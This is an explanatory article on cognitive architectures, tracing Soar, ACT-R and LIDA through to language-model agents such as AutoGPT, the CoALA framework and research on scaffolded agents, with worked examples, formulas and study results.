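# Cognitive architectures, from Soar and ACT-R to language model agents

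## The original idea, and how Soar, ACT-R and LIDA work

A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, detailed enough to run as a computer program. It specifies which memories an agent has, the cycle it uses to choose its next step, and how it learns. The idea comes from cognitive science and early artificial intelligence. Three leading examples are Soar, ACT-R and LIDA. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s, the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, and LIDA grew out of Stan Franklin's work at the University of Memphis. Since 2023, developers have also used the term for software that adds memory, planning and tools to a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text.

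### What stays fixed and what changes

In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird (2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent. Learning changes the knowledge in the modules, but the modules and the connections between them are fixed. A rough way to distinguish knowledge from architecture is to give the agent a new task and see what someone has to rewrite. Those parts are knowledge, and the rest is architecture.

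Soar meets this test strictly. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) notes that all Soar agents run on the same underlying code and that their designers never program at that level. ACT-R is looser in practice, since many of its models add task-specific modules.

The architectures store knowledge in several memories. Working memory holds the information that is currently active, such as the agent's perceptions, goals and partial results. Procedural memory holds skills, usually as production rules, which are if-then rules that test the contents of working memory and then change them or start an action. Declarative memory holds facts. Soar calls its store of facts semantic memory and adds an episodic memory, a record of the agent's experiences.

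Newell wanted such a system for scientific reasons before practical ones. In a 1973 paper, "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win", he complained that experimental psychologists kept posing either-or questions (does memory search run serially or in parallel?) whose answers never combined into an explanation of how a person does anything. He proposed that they instead build complete models, preferably a single model that could perform many tasks. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he wrote that "It is one mind that minds them all" (quoted in Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004, *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*) and offered Soar as a candidate for such a model.

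A fixed structure matters because it limits what a theorist can assume. A psychologist who models only memory for word lists can choose any decision process that fits the data, but one who works within an architecture has to use the same process that already accounts for other tasks, for example mental arithmetic.

### Soar: one decision on the water-jug puzzle

An agent has two unmarked jugs, one holding five gallons and the other three, and unlimited water. It has to end up with exactly one gallon in the smaller jug. It can fill a jug, empty one, or pour one into the other until the source is empty or the target is full. It can solve the problem in four moves by filling the small jug, pouring it into the large one, refilling the small jug, and topping up the large one from it, which leaves one gallon in the small jug.

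Soar calls each possible action, physical or mental, an operator. In each decision cycle, Soar takes in perceptions, uses rules to propose and evaluate operators, selects one, applies it, and sends out any commands. Soar chooses among operators, not rules. Many rules fire in parallel, each contributing knowledge about which operators are possible, which are better, or what happens when one is applied.

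At the start both jugs are empty. The rule that proposes filling tests whether a jug has room, so it matches twice and creates two candidate operators. The rules for emptying and pouring match nothing, because there is no water yet. A fixed decision procedure then looks for preferences, which other rules can create to mark one operator as better than another, or as best, worst or unacceptable. Here there are none. A programmer could add a rule declaring the two candidates equally good, and Soar would then pick one at random. *Part V* of the Soar tutorial, which covers planning and learning, advises against this because not knowing which operator is best differs from knowing that neither is better.

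So the decision fails, and Soar registers an impasse, the state in which the agent's knowledge does not determine what to do next. This impasse is a tie, but impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has selected an operator but does not know how to carry it out. Soar responds by opening a substate, a fresh region of working memory linked to the original problem. The same decision cycle runs there, but the task is now to choose between the tied operators.

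The agent does this by trying each one on a copy of the current state, using general-purpose rules that come with the software. The copy has to include the jugs themselves and not just references to them, or filling a jug in the copy would fill the original too. Suppose the agent tries filling the small jug first. Three gallons in the small jug is neither the goal nor a dead end, so the search continues from there, usually into further ties and substates. If a move leads back to a situation already under consideration, a rule marks it as a failure, and the agent rejects that move. When a line of moves reaches one gallon in the small jug, the success yields a "best" preference. Once the original choice has such a preference, the tie is resolved, the agent fills the small jug, and Soar deletes the substate.

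Soar then stores what the search found as a new rule. Its learning mechanism, chunking, starts whenever a substate produces a result. It lists the items in working memory that were tested by the rule that created the result. Items that belong to the original problem become conditions of the new rule. For items that existed only inside the substate, chunking repeats this step with the rules that created them until it has traced everything to the original problem. The result becomes the new rule's action. In the puzzle, the learned rule would be roughly "if both jugs are empty, the goal is one gallon in the small jug, and filling the small jug is a candidate, then prefer filling the small jug." When the agent meets that situation again, the rule fires at once and no tie occurs.

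Learned rules inherit the faults of the reasoning behind them. The Soar tutorial demonstrates this with the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. With two of each on a bank, the agent finds that sending one missionary across alone leads to failure. It then learns to reject every crossing with one missionary, even the safe one where a cannibal goes along, because a rule that a person wrote is missing a test. The tutorial also adds a rule of thumb that favours states with more people on the far bank. It speeds up the search when learning is off but harms performance when learning is on, because it is sometimes wrong and chunking stores its errors along with its successes.

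Besides chunking, Soar has reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward. It also saves a snapshot of the agent's top-level working memory after every decision. A robot can later search these snapshots to recall where it last saw an object.

### ACT-R: one rule at a time, and memories that fade

ACT-R consists of modules for vision, hand movements, goals, declarative memory and other functions, which work in parallel. Each module communicates with the rest through a buffer that can hold only one chunk, ACT-R's unit of declarative knowledge, such as the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. The production rules have access only to the buffers' contents. When a person searches for a name, thousands of memories may be candidates, but the rules can respond only to the one in the retrieval buffer.

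Several rules may match the buffers at once, but ACT-R fires only one per cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. The choice depends on each rule's utility. In the 2004 version of the theory, utility is U = PG − C, where P is the estimated chance of reaching the goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, typically in time. If the goal is worth 20, a rule with a 90% chance of success and a cost of 5 has a utility of 13, while a rule with a 60% chance and a cost of 1 has a utility of 11. With the usual amount of random noise in the comparison, the first rule wins about 98% of the time. In the current version, as Laird describes it, utilities come from reward. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the last reward.

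The limit of one rule per cycle has effects that psychologists can measure. Anderson and colleagues discuss a 1997 experiment in which people answered a tone by speaking and a visual signal by pressing a key. The tasks took an average of 445 and 279 milliseconds when done separately, and 456 and 283 when done together. The ACT-R model can explain this near-absence of interference despite its central bottleneck, because recognising the tone takes longer than noticing the visual position, so the two tasks need a rule at different moments. For well-practised tasks that share no senses or muscles, the theory allows at most 50 milliseconds of interference. Later experimenters found some interference, probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, which is within that limit, though they argued that their results counted against a central bottleneck.

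ACT-R's account of memory is the part its developers have used most, and it comes down to two short formulas. Every chunk has a base-level activation B, which rises each time the agent uses the chunk and decays afterwards:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the number of seconds since one past use, and d is the rate of decay, by convention 0.5. The chunk's total activation A is B plus whatever activation spreads from the current context. The time to retrieve the chunk is then

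T = F · e^−A

where F is a scaling constant that researchers set for each model.

If the agent used a chunk 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, F is 1 second and context adds no activation, the three terms are 1, 0.316 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.416, so B is about 0.35 and retrieval takes 0.71 seconds. After another 100 seconds without use, the times are 101, 110 and 200 seconds. The terms then add up to 0.266, B is about −1.33, and retrieval takes 3.8 seconds. Most of the loss comes from the most recent use, whose contribution falls from 1 to 0.1. The oldest use loses less than a third of its value, which is why old, well-spaced memories fade slowly.

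In a realistic model, the agent would often fail to retrieve this chunk because its activation has to pass a threshold. Anderson and colleagues report that, across models, retrieving a chunk whose activation is right at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds. With F at 1 second, that relation and the usual noise would give the chunk about a 15% chance of retrieval at the start and well under 1% after the delay.

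The formulas fit human data well where researchers have tested them closely. In a 1985 study, participants spent ten days learning to recognise sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some of the people and places appeared in one sentence, others in three. ACT-R divides the activation that spreads from a concept among the facts attached to it, so its equations predict that the retrieval step will take about twice as long when the person and the place each have three facts as when they each have one. Participants were slower on sentences with three facts for each, and they got faster with practice. The model's predictions correlated with their times at 0.986. Researchers had to estimate only two constants from the data, and neither affects that correlation.

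ACT-R also learns new rules, by merging two that fire in succession. A merged rule begins with low utility, and ACT-R must learn it again several times before it displaces the originals, whereas a learned rule in Soar takes effect immediately. People acquire skills gradually, so researchers who used Soar to model human learning closely had to change it to require repetition too.

### LIDA: a competition for attention

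In ACT-R and Soar, possible actions compete to be selected. LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) adds an earlier competition over what to attend to. Its design follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processes working outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it is made available to all of them.

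*Embodied Intelligence*, a 2022 paper on LIDA, describes three phases in each LIDA cycle. In the understanding phase, the agent uses input from its senses and its memories to update a model of the current situation. In the attention phase, small special-purpose processes called attention codelets scan that model, each for its own kind of content. When a codelet finds a match, it brings the material to the global workspace as part of a coalition, a bundle of related content and the codelets that support it. The workspace has little room, so the coalitions compete, and LIDA broadcasts the winner to the rest of the system. In the last phase, the agent updates its memories from the broadcast and may select an action.

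Suppose a robot is walking towards a door when a ball rolls into its path. One codelet responds to things related to the current goal and puts forward the door, while another responds to sudden movement and puts forward the ball. If the ball's coalition wins, its content is broadcast to every module. Episodic memory can then store the event, procedural memory can supply ways to step aside, and action selection can choose among them. The door remains in the robot's model of the situation and can compete again a moment later. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, add that the outcome of a broadcast strengthens some content for later competitions, so the agent learns what deserves attention.

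In *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011) used evidence from experiments and simulations to estimate when these phases occur in people. They put recognition of a stimulus at 80 to 100 milliseconds after it appears and the conscious broadcast at 200 to 280 milliseconds. *Embodied Intelligence* gives 200 to 500 milliseconds for a whole cycle. This is compatible with ACT-R's 50 milliseconds because a LIDA cycle runs from perception to action, while ACT-R's figure covers the choice and firing of one rule. Deliberate planning takes many cycles in either system.

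### What they share, and what each was for

In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a long-time developer of ACT-R, described what their systems share as the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, procedural memory and declarative memory. Apart from a direct link between perception and motor control, the parts exchange information only through working memory. Procedural memory controls the system by selecting one action at a time, with each taking about 50 milliseconds in models of people. Planning, language and reflection on one's own thinking have no separate modules and must arise from long sequences of these simple cycles. Both architectures learn by adjusting the utility of existing actions and by compiling several steps into one.

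Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental remaining difference between ACT-R and Soar. ACT-R has a small, fixed set of buffers, so a model must repeatedly store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them. This is inconvenient for engineers, but it produces realistic delays and errors that are useful to psychologists. Soar's working memory has no set limit, and when a Soar agent cannot decide what to do, the resulting impasse lets it reason about its indecision. Laird leaves LIDA for later analysis, so the claim of a shared structure does not cover it.

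These choices follow from different aims. ACT-R is designed mainly to predict human behaviour, including response times and patterns of brain activity. Soar is designed mainly to produce capable agents. The project's stated principles are to supply every basic capability that human cognition needs and to make each one run efficiently. Researchers have also built practical agents in ACT-R and models of people in Soar. LIDA's developers present it both as a hypothesis about human minds and as a design for software agents.

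### The cost of supplying knowledge by hand

A person wrote almost everything the water-jug agent knows: the rules for filling, emptying and pouring, the tests for success and for repeated states, and the instruction on how much of the state to copy. If the jugs had been real, someone would also have had to write rules that simulate each action's effects so that the agent could look ahead. Chunking made the agent faster at a problem it could already solve by search. What the agent can learn through chunking depends on the knowledge it brings to the substate.

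This matters less for a theory of human behaviour. An ACT-R researcher can give a model the knowledge a participant would bring to the laboratory and then test whether its timing matches human timing, although the freedom to choose the model's rules makes a good fit easier to get. For a general agent it is a serious obstacle, and ACT-R's own theory suggests why. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, argued that human cognition gets its power from the amount of knowledge it encodes, in many small, simple units. If that is right, a general agent needs an enormous number of these units, and programmers were writing them one at a time.

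The largest Soar system ever built, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules. Together with a sister system for helicopters, it flew the full range of US tactical air missions in simulation during the 1990s. Very few of those rules would help it play a game such as solitaire. Rosie, a later Soar agent, reduced the programming labour by learning from instruction in restricted English. It learned more than 60 games and puzzles, and also errands for a mobile robot. But Laird reports that Rosie makes very little further progress without close human guidance and cannot form new abstract concepts by itself.

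Soar's difficulty has been in using and acquiring facts, not storing them. Its memories have held millions of items while the agent still responded in real time, and designers can load its semantic memory from existing databases. But a fact has no effect until a rule uses it, and Soar can't add new facts to semantic memory automatically.

After forty years of work on Soar, Laird rated it on fifteen capabilities that a humanlike agent should have. He answered "yes" for eight, "partial" for five and "no" for two, including core and commonsense knowledge. He added that a harsher judge would change many of the eight to "partial", because a capability that works in a few demonstrations may not be broad enough for a general agent. He was also unsure why Soar lacks core and commonsense knowledge. It may lack the stock of knowledge that people start with, or its memories and learning mechanisms may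 be unable to represent and acquire that knowledge, or both.

If the problem is a shortage of knowledge, a plentiful outside source would fix it, but such a source would help much less if the architecture could not absorb what it received. Large language models are the first plausible source of this kind. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had them write Soar rules for the water-jug puzzle from plain descriptions. The success rate was above 86%, though the reference material given to the models included worked examples of the same puzzle.

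## Whether a language model in a scaffold is a cognitive architecture

Yuan and colleagues kept Soar and used language models to write its rules. In the spring of 2023, many developers instead did without the rules and wrote small programs that called a language model repeatedly. The best known of these was AutoGPT, which was open source and built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

### How AutoGPT works

Suppose a user wants AutoGPT to compare the prices of three tents and save a short report. The program runs roughly like this:

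1. The user types the goal in ordinary English.
2. The program builds a prompt from the goal, a list of available commands (search the web, read a page, write a file), the recent history, and any stored notes that resemble the current situation.
3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format. The reply contains some reasoning, a plan that splits the goal into subgoals, a criticism of the work so far, and one command, here a web search for the first tent.
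4. The program reads the command out of the reply and runs the search, by default after asking the user's permission.
5. It stores the result as a note, indexed by meaning so that a later step can find it.
6. It builds a new prompt, and GPT-4 judges whether the subgoal is complete and picks the next command. The loop ends when the model issues a command to finish or the user stops it.

GPT-4 keeps nothing between calls. The goal, history and notes persist only because the program saves them as text and puts them back into the prompt. Early versions of the program often repeated themselves or lost track of the task.

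### Scaffold, language agent and LMCA

The program around the model is a scaffold. A language agent is the scaffold and the model together, acting toward a goal over many steps. The term "language model cognitive architecture", or LMCA, comes from Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who had spent about twenty years studying the brain mechanisms of executive function, the direction of one's own thinking. He set out the idea in posts from April 2023. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a later encyclopedia-style entry on LessWrong that Herd edited, treats the two terms as names for the same systems, with "agent" emphasizing the pursuit of goals and "cognitive architecture" emphasizing how much the added parts change what the model can do.

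A sharper distinction between "language agent" and "language model cognitive architecture" (LMCA) is useful. A loop that lets a model use a calculator until it has an answer is a language agent. Calling it an LMCA also implies that the scaffold supplies faculties the model lacks, such as episodic memory.

David Shapiro revived the phrase "cognitive architecture" before Herd did, in his 2021 book *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, which proposed building a mind out of calls to GPT-3. In September 2023, four researchers at Princeton presented the idea in an academic paper.

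Machine-learning researchers normally use "architecture" to mean the layout of a neural network's layers, but this section uses it differently. A developer can replace GPT-4 with a different network and leave AutoGPT's scaffold alone. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "cognitive architecture" in a third sense, for specialised parts that form inside a model during training without anyone designing them.

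### The Princeton argument

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) base their argument on the history of production rules. These rules began in mathematical logic as instructions for rewriting text, such as replacing the string XYZ with XWZ wherever it appears. A set of such rules determines only which strings are reachable, so a definite computation also requires control flow, for example an order of priority among the rules. Newell and others later extended the rules to test an agent's goals and circumstances, and architectures such as Soar supplied the control flow.

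A language model also turns one string into another. Given a prompt X, it adds a continuation Y, so each call works like a rule X → X Y. Many continuations are possible, and the model gives each a probability P(Y | X). After "I went to the", both "market" and "beach" are likely. Sumers and colleagues therefore describe an LLM as a probabilistic production system. On this view a prompting method is a sequence of productions. In self-critique, for instance, the model answers a question (Q), criticises its answer (C), and answers again:

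Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A

Whoever writes the sequence of calls to an LLM supplies the control flow, as Soar's decision cycle does for its rules. Designs that once organised hand-written rules might therefore also organise LLM calls.

The analogy is correct, but X → X Y fits any program that extends text, including the crude word-counting models that preceded LLMs, so it gives little reason to expect that Soar's design in particular will help. A single LLM call can also do more than a Soar rule. A rule contributes one readable piece of knowledge, and a separate procedure makes the choice. An LLM call may recall facts, weigh options and settle on an action, all in weights that people cannot read. Sumers and colleagues accept that this opacity is the main disadvantage. They also treat Soar's distinction between rules and operators as unimportant for language agents and mention impasses only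 in a note.

"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" draws an analogy between language models and production systems. The framework it builds on that analogy has held up better than the analogy itself. It describes an agent by its memories, its actions and its decision cycle. Working memory is a data structure that persists across LLM calls. It is somewhat broader than the model's context window, because each prompt contains only a selection from it. The long-term memories are episodic, semantic (facts) and procedural. Procedural memory consists of the LLM's weights and the agent's code.

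External actions affect a website, a robot or a person. The internal actions are retrieval, which reads from long-term memory; reasoning, which uses the LLM to update working memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. The agent Reflexion, for example, reviews its failed attempts and may record that a kitchen has no dishwasher. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves code that worked and loads it again for similar tasks.

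In each cycle the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. An agent shopping for tents might propose reading a shop's page, looking for reviews and asking the user for a budget, and then call the LLM again to score each option. AutoGPT's model returns a single command, so proposal, evaluation and selection all happen in one call.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such stored text counts as the contents of a mind. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) holds that the roles the scaffold assigns to stored sentences make them the agent's beliefs and desires. *Position* (2025) argues that language agents have no mental states in any traditional sense, and that adding memory does not change this, because observers merely infer a state of mind from the trail of outputs. Laird's definition of a cognitive architecture requires memories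 and processes but not mental states, so this objection need not count against CoALA. *Position* also raises a practical objection that is harder to dismiss. A conventional agent updates an internal state after each step, whereas an LLM may write what looks like a state but contradicts what it wrote earlier. Current agents recover from many such contradictions, but usually because the model detects them, since the scaffold cannot do so on its own.

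### Where the language model fits

In ACT-R, production rules select the next step. Herd replaces this procedural component with an LLM and keeps memory, perception and action around it. He adds that an LLM can do far more in that role than match rules.

The LLM fills the role of ACT-R's rules but works differently. ACT-R tightly limits what its rules can access and adjusts them according to reward. An LLM reads thousands of words at once, and in a typical agent its weights stay the same whether an action succeeds or fails. ACT-R's predictions about human timing depend on its access limits, so they don't carry over to a language model cognitive architecture (LMCA). This matters little for Herd's purposes, because he cares about capability and left open how brainlike the systems would be. But ACT-R's success in fitting human data is no evidence that an LMCA will work.

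Each part of Ron Sun's Clarion architecture has an explicit level, which uses symbols and rules, and an implicit level, which uses neural networks. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) argues that LLMs correspond to human intuition and instinct, because they absorb regularities from a huge amount of repeated experience and produce thoughts a word at a time without surveying the alternatives. He would have LLMs handle everything on the implicit level. The explicit level would prompt them, check the results and overrule them where necessary.

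Herd also compares the LLM to fast, automatic thinking and proposes adding a deliberate layer. But that layer consists largely of further prompts to the same model, so an error in the model's weights can affect both the answer and the check. An explicit rule in Clarion would not share that error, though someone or something has to supply the rule.

Sun wrote before developers began training reasoning models to produce long chains of thought. These models have since closed much of the gap in deliberate reasoning that he described. His point about motivation is less dated. Clarion's goals arise from built-in drives such as affiliation and autonomy, while AutoGPT gets its top-level goal from a user. Sun also says some recent work joining LLMs to cognitive architectures is "not very 'cognitive'". His own standard is a model that researchers have tested against psychological data, and AutoGPT's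 developers did not set out to build one.

Soar's developers have considered a more thorough merger. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues explore using a transformer as a learning and memory component of Soar. The transformer would train in real time on the agent's own experience, whereas an ordinary LLM finishes its training before the agent starts work. LLM-ACTR, a system for manufacturing decisions, instead passes knowledge from a cognitive architecture to an LLM. Its developers run an ACT-R model many times, convert the traces of its decisions into vectors, and transfer them to the LLM.

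In 2025 Laird and two colleagues also compared older cognitive architectures with LLM-based systems by looking for recurring design patterns. They found several of the older patterns in the LLM-based systems and used the missing ones to predict where those systems would fall short. This comparison is more modest than CoALA's, since a system can share a pattern with Soar without being the same kind of system.

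### What has carried over

Fan and Lan's review, which covers work up to July 2026, is the most detailed comparison so far. It compares ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems. Fan and Lan compare individual mechanisms, asking what triggers each one, what it changes, and whether the outcome affects later behaviour.

They score lineage and depth separately. The lineage scale runs from E1, where the newer work explicitly credits the older architecture, through E2 (a matching structure) and E3 (the same problem solved by different means), to E4, a resemblance with no sign of transfer. The depth scale has five levels:

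- D0: the two share an idea or a label, such as "reflection".
- D1: the software offers a function with a similar role, such as a call that saves a memory.
- D2: the relevant state is explicit, as in a stored record of what the agent intends to do.
- D3: a defined trigger sets off the mechanism, as when a robot's uncertainty makes it ask for help.
- D4: experience changes when or how the mechanism operates in future.

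Many frameworks save a checkpoint so that an interrupted agent can resume. A checkpoint preserves the agent's situation, as a Soar substate does, but it only stores state. A Soar impasse also starts a search for a way out and can end in a learned rule. The specialised systems have parts of this sequence. PALADIN sorts tool errors by type and looks up a remedy, Shepherd can rewind a run and branch from an earlier point, and Reflexion carries lessons from one attempt to the next. None of the systems in the review combines these parts.

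By this measure, a lot has carried over. For six of the ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, at least one newer system reaches D4 on some mechanism. But newer systems rarely draw explicitly on the older ones, and most of the matches come from people solving the same problem again.

Fan and Lan find that language model agents lack several couplings between mechanisms. Agents can learn which memories to keep, but no system they reviewed has a single law, like ACT-R's, connecting a memory's activation, its retrieval time and the value of acting on it. Some agents broadcast selected content to all their parts, and others learn which parts to include, but none learns, as LIDA does, which content to admit next from the results of a broadcast. The agents also lack Soar's chain from impasse to learned rule, a lasting commitment to a goal with explicit conditions for reconsidering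 it, and an estimate of uncertainty that follows a decision from planning through to stopping. Fan and Lan dropped a sixth gap during the review after finding that a system called GraSP already combined choosing skills, checking them, repairing them and falling back on fresh planning.

They blame the gaps partly on how people build agents. Separate teams write the memory, the scheduler and the error handling as replaceable parts, and benchmarks score each part on its own. Another cause is that agents store plans and lessons in natural language, whose meaning depends on how a later model call interprets it.

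The review describes these scores as provisional. One person assigned them, and each records the deepest example found, which may be a research prototype that few people use. The review also does not claim that adding the missing couplings would improve performance. A coupling that helps explain human memory may not be useful in a software tool.

A module's name is even weaker evidence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, audited an agent whose documentation lists 25 cognitive mechanisms. For 18 of them, the computed value never reached the system's output. Its "global workspace" relied on a fixed table of importance scores, and a 15-stage "brain" pipeline ended in one ordinary LLM call that used none of seven intermediate results. The audit covered only one system, and LLM-driven agents did the first pass, with no second pass to measure their reliability.

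A broader survey suggests the problem is common but usually smaller. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the 59 most popular Python projects on GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. In 42% of them, the documentation cited at least one code file that did not exist, and most of the missing files never appeared in the project's visible history. However, the median affected project was missing only 8% of the files it cited, and the survey did not test whether the existing files did what their names suggest.

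### Five cases

Laird's definition is a better test than a project's name of whether a system is a cognitive architecture. It requires a fixed structure that works across tasks. Drawing on Soar and ACT-R, one can also ask what determines the system's next step and whether it learns from what happens.

| System | Fixed? | General? | What determines the next step? | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
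| Reasoning model alone | Yes | Yes | The model | Not after training |
| AutoGPT | Yes | Yes | Mostly the model | It stores notes |
| Workflow for one benchmark | Yes | No | The program | Usually not |
| Coding agent with notes and a task list | Mostly | Largely | Mostly the model | Notes and reusable scripts |
| CogRec (Soar with an LLM) | Yes | Soar is, its rules are not | Soar | New rules |

A reasoning model fits the idea of a cognitive architecture surprisingly well if its weights count as knowledge, and the network's layout and the procedure for generating text count as the fixed part. Only the prompt then has to change for a new task. But that fixed part explains very little. It doesn't specify how the model stores a fact or chooses between two plans, which training determines. The model also retains nothing between conversations unless other software saves it.

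AutoGPT adds a loop and a memory system to a language model. Both stay the same whether the task concerns tents or tax law, so AutoGPT qualifies as a cognitive architecture in a minimal sense. The program ensures that another model call follows each command, and the model determines nearly everything else. AutoGPT can consult its notes about a failed search, but its hundredth search uses the same weights and instructions as its first.

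The benchmark workflow most clearly fails Laird's test for an architecture. Suppose a developer writes a program that asks an LLM for five solutions to a programming problem, runs the tests on each, and submits the one that passes the most. The program firmly controls the process, but someone would have to rewrite it for a different kind of task, so by that test it is task knowledge, even if its developer calls it an architecture. Sumers and colleagues similarly distinguish a predefined chain of prompts from an agent that responds to its environment.

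Current coding agents are the strongest candidates among systems built around an LLM. They can read files, run commands, keep a task list, and leave notes for later sessions. An agent that saves a script and reuses it the next week has added to its procedural memory in CoALA's sense. It is less clear how much the architecture, rather than the model, controls what the agent does. On Fan and Lan's scale, a task list by itself is a stored intention, which is D2. It reaches D3 only if the software acts on it, for example by preventing the run from ending while items remain. If the software leaves that to the model, the list serves as a reminder. A better model will use the reminder better, but that improvement comes more from the model than from the architecture. I would count such an agent as a cognitive architecture in the engineering sense but not in Newell's, because its fixed parts constrain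 its thinking too little to serve as a theory of it.

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) qualifies most easily as a cognitive architecture, because Soar still controls the system. It recommends films and local businesses. Suppose one rule favours *Dune* for its genre and another favours *The Godfather* for its rating. Soar reaches an impasse, and a bridge module turns the contents of working memory into a prompt that lists the user's history, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. The LLM picks a film and gives numbered reasons. The module converts the reasons into conditions and the choice into an action, and Soar stores them as a new rule so that it can handle similar cases without the LLM. Hu and colleagues report better accuracy on three public data sets.

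CogRec's learning step is looser than Soar's. Ordinary chunking works from the rules that produced a result, while CogRec relies on the reasons the LLM states, which may not be the ones that determined its answer. The paper's example rule proposes any candidate from a genre the user likes, without ranking it above the others. If the list had two science-fiction films, the rule would propose both, and Soar would reach another tie. The paper describes the printed rule as simplified, so the working version may include the missing preference.

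## The argument that added faculties make a model much more capable

A system can qualify as a cognitive architecture and still do no better than the model inside it. Herd's claim in April 2023 was about performance. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), he wrote that loops like AutoGPT's would very likely "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the models they ran on, and he gave fuller reasons later that month. His argument has four premises:

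1. LLMs lack executive function and episodic memory, which people rely on for any long task.
2. Simple software can supply both, by prompting the model again and by storing text for later retrieval.
3. The faculties strengthen one another, so adding several brings more than the sum of their separate benefits.
4. The work needs no expensive training, so hobbyists and small companies will do it as well as large laboratories.

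Herd concluded that AI capability might rise quickly, and that language agents might become the first AI systems general enough to threaten humanity. He listed ways this forecast could fail. For example, repeated calls to a large model take time and cost money, and developers might get further by building larger models.

### What a language model lacks

A user asks a chatbot for a travel plan, notices that it ignored the budget, and asks again. In Herd's account, the user is supplying the executive function by holding the goal, judging the answer and deciding to try something else. The LLMs of early 2023 could not do this themselves. They did not recognise when a decision was important enough to think about in several ways, and they could not look for missing information before deciding. Herd allowed that they probably had some limited executive function.

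Reasoning models now plan, check and backtrack in their chains of thought without a scaffold, so this premise needs revising. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, give the most detailed comparison of model and human reasoning. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking up a problem or assessing one's own knowledge, and had GPT-4.1 mark them in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models. They also collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud on 30 problems and ran 15 of the models on the same problems.

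The models' traces contained every element that people used, but people and models differed in when they used them. On problems with no set procedure and no easily checked answer, people kept checking their work at about the usual rate and talked more about their goals and their own limits. The models did less of all three. The models' failures were also harder to see. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of human transcripts fell from 1.81 when the answer was right to 1.02 when it was wrong, while the models' fell by only 0.18.

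People leave well-practised steps unsaid when they talk, so the transcripts may understate some of what they do. The direct comparison also used fairly small open-weight models, well behind today's best. Still, the study suggests that reasoning models have most of the skills of executive function but use them at the wrong times. Herd's premise about episodic memory has held up better, because models still have no episodic memory of their own.

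### Why AutoGPT disappointed

Herd thought executive function would be easy to add. AutoGPT often repeated itself and lost track, which he compared to the behaviour of people with prefrontal cortex damage. He suggested simple remedies, such as asking the model whether its recent actions looked repetitive and periodically putting the long-term goal back into the prompt.

AutoGPT did poorly on *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions that are easy for people but require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4, it correctly answered 14.4% of the easiest questions, 0.4% of the middle group and none of the hardest. GPT-4 alone scored about 9%, 2.6% and zero, and people scored 92% overall. AutoGPT's loop helped a little on short tasks and seems to have hurt on longer ones, where executive function should have mattered most.

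If a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish about 36% of its attempts. If a checking prompt repairs half of the mistakes, the agent finishes 60%, which is the kind of gain Herd had in mind. But in AutoGPT the same model does the work and the checking. If the check also spoils 3% of the steps that were right, the completion rate falls to 33%, which is worse than with no check. A scaffold's value therefore depends heavily on how good the model's judgement already is.

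Added faculties did help with less demanding goals. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by an LLM. Each character had a memory of its experiences, made plans, and periodically reflected on what its memories implied. One hundred people ranked how believable the characters' interview answers were, both with all three faculties and with some or all removed. These rankings gave the full design a rating of 29.9. The rating fell to 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 without any of the three. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in the characters' place received 23.0.

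This is good evidence that memory makes a character more convincing, as expected, since a character with no memory can't say what it did yesterday. It is much weaker evidence that memory makes an agent more competent. A shopkeeper character can lose track of its stock and still be believable, but an agent that buys things for its user would fail at its task if it made the same kind of mistake.

### The hairbrush, and whether faculties compound

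Herd illustrates how faculties strengthen one another with an agent that fails to order a hairbrush online. With episodic memory alone, the agent would search its notes for text resembling "order a hairbrush" and might find an old conversation about hair care. With executive function as well, it first calls the model again to ask which part of the task is difficult, then searches for memories that could help with that part. If the trouble is the checkout page, it searches for times it ordered other things from similar sites. If it couldn't find a hairbrush at all, it searches for cases where the product had another name or appeared only in a picture.

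This is plausible, and it resembles what competent people do, but the same connection can multiply errors. An agent that blames the checkout page when the problem is an expired card will retrieve the wrong episodes, and may then save a false lesson that it retrieves next time. Soar's chunking has the same weakness.

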